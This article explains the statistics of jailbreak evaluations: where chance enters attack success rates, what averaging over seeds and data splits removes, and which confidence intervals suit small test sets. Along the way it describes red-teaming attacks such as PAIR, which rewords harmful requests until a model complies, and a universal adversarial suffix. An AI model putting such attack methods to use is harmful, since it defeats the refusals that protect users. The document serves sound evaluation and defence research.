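# Averaging jailbreak test results over random seeds and data splits

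## How a jailbreak evaluation produces a success rate, and where chance enters

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as a request to write a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of producing inputs, meant to make the model comply anyway. To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers try it on a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which it succeeds. They use these rates to rank attacks, compare models and argue that a defence works.

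Chance affects the success rate, so the same attack on the same model might succeed on 69 of 100 requests today and 65 tomorrow. Researchers usually address this by repeating the test and averaging the results, most often over random seeds and sometimes over different divisions of the data. The meaning of the average depends on which part of the test they repeated.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

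Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the procedure out in symbols. It starts from a set of n harmful requests, or prompts, P. The attack turns each prompt into a rewritten version, τ(P). The model under test, L, returns a response, R = L(τ(P)). A judge J, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, receives the response together with the original prompt and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The ASR is the mean of those ones and zeros:

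ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)]

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 100 harmful prompts, includes results for an attack called PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model rewords the request and revises the wording based on the target model's replies. A third model, Llama-3-70B, judged whether the attack had succeeded. PAIR's success rate was 69% against Vicuna and 0% against Llama-2, both open models.

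Chance can enter this procedure in five places, starting with the choice of prompts. Whoever wrote or collected them could have chosen others, and many researchers then cut the list to save computing time. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) cite evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and complain that in many cases researchers documented their selection poorly or not at all. Chance also affects selections that are documented. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept the prompts on which at least two models responded unsafely and ranked these by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, for a total of 264. Other screening models or other reviewers would have produced a different set.

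The attack's search is another source of chance. PAIR's rewording model runs at a temperature of one. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word); at zero, the model always takes the most likely token. At one, two runs of PAIR try different rewordings, and one run may find one that works while the other exhausts its budget. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, add that a search often includes a judge, whose errors affect which candidates are kept. An attack that uses a fixed, hand-written template involves no search, so it doesn't have this source of chance.

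Training the model under test also involves chance. Everyone who tests a released model is testing the result of the same training run, so this randomness matters only when researchers train a defence themselves and make a claim about the method rather than the single copy they trained.

The model's response is the most familiar source of chance. Above temperature zero, the same input can bring a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. Chao and colleagues set the temperature of their target models to zero, as did Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *HarmBench*, another widely used benchmark. This removes most of the variation, but not all. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each prompt five times to each of four models at temperature zero, and 5 to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once. Beyer and colleagues object to temperature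 zero because deployed chatbots do not normally use it and because always returning the most likely response leaves nothing to resample.

The judge is the last source of chance, because a language model used as a judge has its own temperature. In an example from Monteuuis and colleagues, the judge always labels seven of ten responses harmful and labels each of the other three, which are borderline, harmful half the time. The ASR can then range from 70% to 100% with the same attack and responses (each extreme occurs one time in eight). Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes the labels repeatable but not necessarily correct. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. Llama-3-70B agreed with the humans on 90.7% of them, while a rule that searches for set phrases agreed on 56.0%.

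Evaluators choose the judge and settings such as response length rather than drawing them at random. These choices can affect the success rate more than everything described above. For attacks that translate the request into a little-used language, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge with stricter instructions. Rerunning the test would not close that gap, because each judge would produce roughly the same figure as before.

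### What a random seed fixes

A computer program normally makes its random choices using a generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a researcher who records the seed can in principle replay a run exactly, or change the seed to get a new sequence.

Reusing a seed may not reproduce a result exactly, because the seed controls only the choices that the program takes from the random number generator. The graphics processors that run these models can add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly. These differences rarely matter in a single response but can matter a great deal over a whole training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained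 a small model twice from its original seed, with identical starting weights. The set of jailbreaks that worked on the retrained models was barely more similar to the original model's set than the sets for models trained from a different seed were.

The word also does not tell a reader which random choices the seed controlled. "Averaged over five seeds" can describe at least four experiments:

- **Five responses.** Larsen's five seeds are five responses to each prompt, drawn at each of four temperatures. The model stays the same, and so does the input.
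- **Five attack runs.** Monteuuis and colleagues use seeds 0 to 4 to start the attack's search afresh, so the rewritten prompts differ from one seed to the next.
- **Five trained models.** In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which presents a defence that rescales selected internal components of a model, the seeds (three of them, in this case) are repetitions of the defence's training.
- **Five subsets of the data.** A seed can also drive the shuffle that picks, say, 100 prompts out of 400. Five seeds then mean five partly overlapping test sets.

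A single study can contain several of these layers. Chang and colleagues started from 75 models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had trained from scratch and released: three for each of 25 recipes for training data, differing only in their seed. They gave each of those the same safety training twice with the examples in a different order. From each of the resulting 150 models they drew 20 responses to every prompt. An average over any one layer leaves the others where they were: twenty responses from one model cannot show what a second training run would have produced. (Maple and colleagues also write of 264 "seed prompts". These are simply the original requests before any attack changes them, and have nothing to do with random numbers.)

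### Test sets and data splits

Three public test sets are common in this literature. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, though Beyer and colleagues list the set at 520. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 110 come with an image. The other 400 are text-only and comprise 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with a passage of context. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories of misuse, plus 100 harmless requests on matching topics to detect models that refuse too much. The set is deliberately small so that new attacks can be tested faster, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

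Some jailbreak benchmarks share prompts. Of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. JailbreakBench and AdvBench are therefore not fully independent tests of an attack.

A data split divides the prompts into one part for building an attack or defence and another for testing it. An evaluation needs a split whenever the attack or defence is built by learning from prompts. In the AdvBench paper, for example, the attack was a single string meant to work when added to any harmful request. The search for the string used 25 prompts, and the test used 100 others. Against Llama-2, the string succeeded on 88% of the first group and 84% of the second. That gap is equivalent to one success among the 25 prompts, since 22 successes make 88% and 21 make 84%. If the string had worked only on the prompts used to find it, its success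 rate on the other 100 would have been far lower.

An attack that builds a separate rewording for each request needs such a split less, since a real attacker would already have the request. But the attack's settings still have to be chosen. Maple and colleagues tried each attack in many configurations on about 15 development prompts, kept the configurations with the highest success rates, and left the development prompts out of the results. Mazeika and colleagues officially divide HarmBench into 100 validation prompts and 410 test prompts, and forbid tuning on the test prompts. For defences, Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained on prompts from one dataset will look more robust than it really is if it is tested on the same dataset or a similar one.

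The split of the prompts is also random. A different 25 prompts would have produced a different string, and a different 100 would have produced a different test score, so some researchers repeat the split several times and average the scores.

### Four prompts and three seeds

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on four prompts and repeats the test with three seeds. A 1 marks a success.

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Success rate for the prompt |
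|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 = 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 = 67% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 = 33% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/3 = 0% |
| **ASR for the seed** | **3/4 = 75%** | **1/4 = 25%** | **2/4 = 50%** | **6/12 = 50%** |

Each column gives one ASR: 75%, 25% and 50%, with an average of 50%. Each row gives the success rate of one prompt, and the four rates also average 50%, as they must, because both averages count the same six successes in twelve cells. (A rule that counted a prompt as broken after any single success would read 75% off the same table.)

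The bottom row varies because the same four prompts gave different outcomes when tried again, while the right-hand column varies mostly because some prompts are easier to break than others. Each added seed adds a column. With 300 seeds the average would be stable, but it would still be the average for prompts A, B, C and D. More seeds would not show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. If D were replaced with a prompt as easy to break as A, the success rate would be 9/12, or 75%.

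In the extreme case where A and B always succeed and C and D always fail, every seed gives exactly 50%, so the spread over seeds is zero. The result looks perfectly stable even though it is based on only four prompts.

Three tries are also a small sample for judging a single prompt. The right-hand column estimates the per-prompt success probability, the chance that one fresh attempt succeeds. The zero for prompt D does not show that D is safe, because even if that chance were 20%, three failures in a row would happen about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

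The meaning of a column depends on what the seed controlled. If the seeds are independent responses, the entries for A and B under seed 2 are unrelated, and shuffling the entries within any row would lose no information. If each seed is a separately trained model, a column holds the results for one model. The 25% under seed 2 may then mean that this model is harder to jailbreak in general, so its outcomes on different prompts are correlated. If each seed picks its own subset of prompts, the columns no longer share all their rows, and the results don't fill a complete table.

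An average taken from such a table might indicate what a rerun of the test would give, or what the test would give on other prompts. More seeds (columns) help with the first, but only for the stages that the seeds redraw. The second requires more prompts (rows) and some idea of which other prompts are meant. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the success probability over a distribution of prompts, which the evaluator should specify. In practice, people pick test prompts by hand or with a filter, and a filter narrows the population. The MLCommons procedure discards any request that drew unsafe responses from fewer than two of its 12 screening models, so its 264 prompts cannot represent the requests that nearly every model refuses.

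## Theory: which variance averaging removes

The error in a success rate comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the responses. A short derivation gives the size of each part and how far repetition can reduce the total.

### The variance of a success rate

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random from a much larger population of harmful requests and collects K responses to each. Every prompt has its own success probability, p.

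The success probability p differs from prompt to prompt, and its variance over the population is the between-prompt variance, V. Each attempt with a given prompt is a weighted coin toss with variance p(1 − p), which is zero if the prompt always or never works and highest, at 0.25, if it works half the time. The average of this variance over the population is the within-prompt variance, W.

Averaging K independent responses to a prompt divides the coin-toss variance by K. It does nothing to V, because all K responses share the same p. The measured rate for one randomly chosen prompt therefore has variance V + W/K, and averaging over n independent prompts divides that by n:

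variance of the ASR = V/n + W/(nK)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding more prompts shrinks both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this split for language-model tests in general, and much of the later work starts from it.

With one response per prompt, V + W equals ASR × (1 − ASR), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. A single pass through the prompts therefore gives an error bar that covers both sources of chance, but separating them requires at least two responses per prompt.

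The four prompts and three seeds tabulated earlier illustrate the calculation. For a prompt with observed rate p, the estimated variance across seeds is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), where the last factor corrects for the small number of tries. This is 0.33 for each of the prompts at 67% and 33% and zero for the other two, so the average, which estimates W, is 0.17. The four observed rates have a variance of 0.19. Of this, W/3 = 0.06 is the coin-toss noise that remains after averaging over three seeds, which leaves 0.13 for V.

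Each repeat has to be a newly generated response. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of language-model judges, found that the service relaying its requests had stored earlier answers and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated calls, so the noise between repeats looked like zero.

### A worked case with 100 prompts

In an example set of 100 prompts, 50 never work (p = 0), 30 work half the time (p = 0.5) and 20 always work (p = 1). The ASR is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 35%. Only the 30 borderline prompts contribute to the within-prompt variance, so W = 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The between-prompt variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is 0.275 − 0.1225 = 0.1525.

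| Design | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 prompts, 5 responses each | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 100 prompts, unlimited responses | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 200 prompts, 1 response each | 200 | 3.4 points |

Doubling the number of prompts narrows the error bar more than any number of repeats would. Two-thirds of the variance here is between prompts, so repeats can narrow the error bar by at most 18%.

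The ratio of W to V determines how much repetition can help. In an example from Miller, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice as large as V. Two responses per prompt then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises raising K until W/K is much smaller than V.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove W, although it takes less compute than repeated sampling. At temperature zero, a borderline prompt either always works or never does. If 15 of the 30 borderline prompts always work and the other 15 never do, the ASR is still 35% and W is zero, but V rises from 0.1525 to 0.2275. The standard error is then 4.8 points, the same as for one response per prompt at the original temperature, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The ASR can also shift if the borderline prompts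 don't split evenly.

Measurements fit this account. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on a code-reasoning test at two temperatures. Most of the noise was within questions at temperature 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues estimated success probabilities for 100 prompts. The average was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the individual probabilities became much more varied as the temperature rose.

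### These prompts, or prompts like these

The formula so far measures uncertainty about a population of prompts. Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the prompts on the list, for example when checking whether a software update has made a model weaker against a fixed set of known attacks. The choice of prompts is then not a source of error, so V/n drops out and only W/(nK) remains. In the worked case, the standard error for these exact 100 prompts is 2.7 points with one response each and 1.2 with five, and it approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

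The same 35% could be estimating either of these two quantities, or estimands. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, treats them separately. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and compares intervals for several models on a set of difficult science questions. For benchmark accuracy, the usual interval, based on the spread of scores across questions, was much too wide because it included uncertainty about the choice of questions. The announcement adds that two models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

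Most claims about jailbreaks concern the wider population of requests, because anyone deploying a defence expects attackers to go beyond the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. But the V/n term treats the prompts as a random draw, so if the list was hand-picked or filtered, the error bar applies only to requests that the same selection process would produce.

### When all the prompts share one run

The derivation also assumed that luck on one prompt is independent of luck on another. This assumption fails when every prompt depends on the same random event. For example, some attacks search for one string to add to every request, and a lucky search raises the success rate on many prompts together. The same problem arises when researchers train a defence themselves, because every prompt is affected by the randomness in that training run.

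Let U be the run variance, the variance of the true success rate from one run to the next. With R runs, and K now counting all the responses to a prompt across those runs, the variance becomes:

variance of the ASR = V/n + W/(nK) + U/R

Only more runs reduce the last term. Suppose the run standard deviation in the worked case is 5 points, so U = 0.0025. With one run and one response per prompt, the standard error is 6.9 points. Drawing five responses per prompt from the same run lowers it to 6.5 points. Five runs with one response per prompt also produce 500 responses in total, but lower it to 4.7 points.

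Whether a seed belongs in W or U depends on what it controls. Wang points out that sampling seeds affect each question separately, while a training seed affects all of them together. PAIR, the attack that runs a separate search to reword each request, belongs with the sampling seeds because the randomness in its search differs from prompt to prompt and averages out over many prompts. But if the researcher runs each search only once and then collects five responses to the wording it found, the search's randomness stays fixed across all five and counts towards V.

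A new run can make some prompts easier and others harder without changing the overall rate. The formula omits this effect, and Wang's distinction does not cover it neatly. The effect adds another variance term, which shrinks as the number of prompts times the number of runs grows. Extra responses from the same run cannot reduce this term.

An experiment with an older language model, BERT, shows that ignoring variation in either prompts or runs can make evidence look stronger than it is. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies from different seeds and compared two ways of reducing gender bias, using a test built on 60 occupations. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing new sets from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculating the result. When they resampled only the seeds, the difference between the methods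 looked convincing, with a p-value of 0.005. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence.

A shared judge creates a similar term. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula in which the part due to differences between judges shrinks only with more judges, however many prompts and responses there are.

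### Why 500 responses are not 500 trials

Five responses to each of 100 prompts give 500 ones and zeros. For prompts like these, leaving run variance aside, the standard error is 4.1 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 43%. Putting n = 500 into the textbook formula gives a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 500), or 2.1 points, which makes the interval too narrow, at 31% to 39%.

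The five responses to a prompt are correlated, so pooling them as if they were independent understates the variance. If a prompt has succeeded four times, it will probably succeed a fifth time, so the fifth response adds little information. The variance is understated by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, known as the design effect, where K is the number of responses per prompt and ρ = V/(V + W) is the intraclass correlation. Here ρ is 0.67 and K is 5, which gives a design effect of 3.7, so the 500 responses carry about as much information as 136 independent ones.

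Clustered standard errors correct for this. The calculation subtracts the overall ASR from every outcome, adds up the differences within each cluster (here, each prompt), squares each cluster's total, and sums the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the total number of responses gives the standard error.

The clustered calculation accounts for the correlation by adding each prompt's differences before squaring. A prompt that succeeds five times out of five has five differences of 0.65, which add up to 3.25, or 10.6 when squared. The pooled formula squares each difference separately, which gives a total of only 2.1. Over all 100 prompts, the clustered calculation gives a standard error of 4.1 points. When every prompt has the same number of responses, a shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the 100 success rates by √100.

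Miller recommends clustering mainly for tests that contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Jailbreak test sets can have the same structure if many prompts come from one template. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 25 prompts per template, with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, would give a design effect of 3.4. When prompts share templates, the template should be the cluster, which also accounts for repeated responses to each prompt.

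Kaur also found a published result that mixes the two units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses drawn for each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is unknown, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

Pooling can also make the error bar too wide. For the fixed list of 100 prompts, the correct standard error was 1.2 points, but pooling gave 2.1. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026) ran language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found errors in both directions. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for those 99 problems. With correct intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15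 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking of 16.

### What "±" can mean after a seed average

Suppose a paper reports 35% with a "±" after averaging five seeds, where each seed draws one new response to each of the 100 prompts. There are three common readings:

- **Standard deviation over seeds.** In the worked case this is about 2.7 points. It describes how much the score moves between reruns, and it does not shrink as the number of seeds grows.
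- **Standard error of the mean over seeds.** This divides the standard deviation by √5, giving 1.2 points.
- **95% confidence interval.** This multiplies the standard error by 2.8, giving 3.4 points.

Readers cannot interpret the number without knowing which of these the paper used. All three also leave out prompt sampling, because every seed used the same prompts. A 95% interval for prompts like these would be about ±8 points. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for also leaving out prompt sampling.

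The multiplier is 2.8 rather than the familiar 1.96 because 1.96 assumes that the standard deviation is known. Five scores give only a rough estimate of it, which can be much too small if the scores happen to lie close together. Student's t-distribution allows for this. For a 95% interval, its multiplier is 4.3 with three seeds and 2.8 with five, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of seeds grows. Three seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points would therefore give an interval of ±6.8 points.

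When the seeds control only the responses, individual outcomes give a better estimate of the resulting variance than overall scores do. Each prompt gives its own estimate of the variance from sampling responses, and averaging 100 of these is far more reliable than comparing five overall scores. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five responses each, the estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual outcomes. This method doesn't extend to separately trained models, because five models give only five observations for estimating the variance between training runs.

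A paper can report the two kinds of uncertainty separately or combine them. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports one figure for the spread over sampling seeds and another for the uncertainty across test problems. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three training seeds, combines the two. It estimates the variance due to the choice of participants by resampling them, adds the variance over seeds divided by three, and uses the t-distribution for three seeds. In jailbreak research, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) similarly combines each seed's standard error with the variance between seeds.

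In the worked case with five runs, adding the two parts gives 4.8 points rather than the exact 4.7, because both parts contain some of the response noise. Averaging the five seeds' standard errors and dividing by √5 would repeat the pooling mistake, because every seed shares the same prompt-sampling error. With no run variance, this would turn 4.8 points into 2.1.

### Comparing results prompt by prompt

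The error bars on two models' separate success rates are a poor guide to whether one model is harder to jailbreak than the other. If both models face the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises both rates, and much of that shared effect cancels in the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends using paired differences, which means subtracting one model's success rate from the other's on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences.

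Suppose a defence lowers the success probability of the 30 borderline prompts from 0.5 to 0.2 and has no effect on the others. The ASR falls from 35% to 26%, a drop of 9 points. Ignoring run variance, the standard error of that drop is:

| Analysis | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate rates | 6.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Paired differences | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |

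The drop is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The paired analysis detects it with one response per prompt, while an analysis of two separate rates would miss it even with five.

Pairing also makes repetition more useful, because once the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels, most of the remaining noise is response noise, which averaging reduces. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that the noise within questions was usually larger than the noise between them on paired comparisons. On a coding test with 164 questions, combining pairing with averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Those tests scored correct answers, so the size of the gain may not be the same for jailbreaks.

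Pairing the prompts does not remove random variation between training runs, so if the defence involves training, its U/R term stays in the comparison. Sellam and colleagues show that pairing can also reduce this variation when both versions start from the same trained copy, because they then share the random effects of that copy's training.

Miller also gives a formula for planning such a comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, the number of prompts should be 7.85 times the variance of the paired differences, divided by δ². The 9-point drop would need about 138 prompts with one response per model, or 43 with five. (At 43 prompts the normal approximation behind the formula is itself doubtful.)

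*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these methods to more than two models, using a statistical model that reproduces the paired test when there are only two. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds terms for the wording of instructions and the choice of judge. In a safety test with 141 responses to score, differences between repeats of the same call accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

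### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

If a new prompt costs no more than a repeat, the worked case has already settled the matter: use new prompts, with one response each. But writing and checking a prompt takes effort, and some attacks need a long search before they produce anything to test. Let each prompt cost as much as c responses, on top of the responses themselves. A budget of C then pays for n = C/(c + K) prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives:

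variance of the ASR = (V + W/K) × (c + K) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One, VK, grows with the number of repeats, and the other, cW/K, falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best K = √(c × W/V)

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule. In the worked case W/V is 0.49, so five responses per prompt are best only if a prompt costs about as much as 51 responses. The exact number of responses per prompt matters little. If a prompt costs as much as ten responses, two responses per prompt are best, but using one or five raises the standard error by only about 5%.

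Run variance changes the answer. Suppose the budget allows 500 attempts, starting a new run adds no overhead, and the run standard deviation is again 5 points.

| How the 500 attempts are used | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 run, 5 responses each | 6.5 points |
| 500 prompts, 1 run, 1 response each | 5.4 points |
| 100 prompts, 5 runs, 1 response each per run | 4.7 points |
| 167 prompts, 3 runs, 1 response each per run | 4.4 points |

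The best number of prompts is √(500 × V/U), or about 175, which leaves enough for roughly three runs. When each run means training another model, a run takes more compute, so it is better to use more prompts and responses per run. But a single run gives no estimate of U.

For a fixed list of prompts, extra responses should go to the borderline prompts, since repeating a prompt that always gives the same result adds nothing. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends collecting a few responses to every question in a pilot, then adding more in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. If the evaluator in the worked case knew which 30 prompts were borderline, concentrating the repeats on them would cut the standard error for the fixed list from 1.2 points to 0.7. The standard error for the wider set of similar prompts would only fall from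 4.1 points to 4.0. The pilot must also be large enough to identify the borderline prompts, because with two responses each, half of them would give the same result twice and appear not to be borderline.

Repeating only a random subset of tasks takes fewer runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a plan of five runs on each of 880 coding tasks, when only 1,100 of the 4,400 results can be collected. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the second results mostly match the first, the missing runs probably would too, which justifies a narrower interval for the full plan. Compared with choosing 1,100 results at random, this gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

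## Theory and simulation: error bars for small test sets

Turning a standard error into a 95% confidence interval requires an assumption about how estimates scatter around the true rate. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, which puts the limits 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With 50 or 100 prompts, this works well enough for a success rate near 50%. For a rate near zero, which a defence's developers aim for, the same formula can produce an interval of zero width.

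### The binomial model

Suppose a researcher tries an attack once on each of n prompts and counts s successes. If the outcomes are independent and each has the same probability θ of being a success, s follows the binomial distribution:

P(s successes) = C(n, s) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s prompts out of n, θ is the true ASR, and r = s/n is the observed rate, which estimates θ.

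Random sampling justifies giving every prompt the same success probability, even when some are much easier to break than others. Before the draw, every place on the list has the same chance of going to an easy prompt, and therefore the same overall success probability. This argument does not apply to a fixed list, for which a binomial interval is too wide.

Independence is easier to violate. Shared templates, shared training runs and pooled responses all break it. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples but can't correct a wrong n. The paper counts 1,000 prompts with five seeds each as n = 5,000. At a rate near 50% this gives about ±1.4 points, while 1,000 independent prompts would give ±3.1. The right figure for new prompts is somewhere between these two.

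The model also takes the judge's labels as given, so none of the intervals below allows for a judge that mislabels responses.

### Four intervals

The normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval, is the familiar one, with z = 1.96 for 95%:

r ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Its weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may itself be far off. The Wilson interval instead considers every candidate value of θ, works out the standard error that this θ would imply, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of r. In symbols, it keeps every θ for which (r − θ)² ≤ z² × θ(1 − θ)/n. Solving this quadratic gives the limits:

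[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the θ at which the probability of s or fewer successes is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the θ at which the probability of s or more is 2.5%. Software calculates these limits using beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(s, n − s + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(s + 1, n − s). With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 100%.

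A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of θ is before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the distribution after the test is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Given that prior, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. For a confidence interval, the 95% is how often the method produces an interval containing θ over many repetitions, not the probability that θ lies inside any single interval.

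| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| 25 of 50 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 35.5% to 64.5% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% | 42.1% to 57.9% |

When the observed rate is 50%, the choice of formula barely affects the interval, and tripling the number of prompts narrows it far more. When the observed rate is zero after 50 trials, the Wald interval has zero width, while the other three have upper limits of about 7%.

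### Zero successes and the rule of three

If an attack's true success rate is 2%, a test on 50 prompts will produce no successes 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). The 95% Wald interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

For 1 success in 50, the Wald interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, and the Wilson interval from 0.4% to 10.5%. With 50 prompts, the Wald interval extends below zero for any nonzero success rate under 7.1%. The same failures occur near 100%. An attack that breaks all 50 prompts gets a Wald interval from 100% to 100%.

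When there are no successes, a rough upper limit takes one division. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The largest θ that remains plausible, in the sense that such a clean result would still occur 5% of the time, solves:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so:

θ ≈ 3/n

This rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% for 50 prompts, and the exact limit is 5.8%. The limit is one-sided, so the full 5% risk of error is the risk that the true rate is higher. The two-sided intervals in the table allow only 2.5% for that risk, so the 3 becomes 3.7 and the limit rises to about 7%.

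PAIR's rate of 0% against Llama-2 on JailbreakBench's 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3% on similar prompts. To put the limit below 1%, a tester needs about 300 prompts without a success. Even that limit may not be reassuring. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that works 1% of the time has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 400.

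If a model refuses all five attempts at each of 50 prompts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the jailbreak success rate at 1.2%, treating the 250 responses as independent. But if prompts tend to give the same result each time, the evidence is worth little more than 50 trials, and the limit is still near 6%. Results that are all zero contain no information about this correlation, and their clustered standard error is also zero, so the cautious choice is to count prompts rather than responses.

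### How often the intervals work

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these formulas on simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) states that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, which justifies the Wald interval. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true rate and can check whether each interval contains it. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate.

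Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100%. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the simulation with five seeds. At 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was even lower for smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed outcomes, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary and covered the true rate more than 95% of the time.

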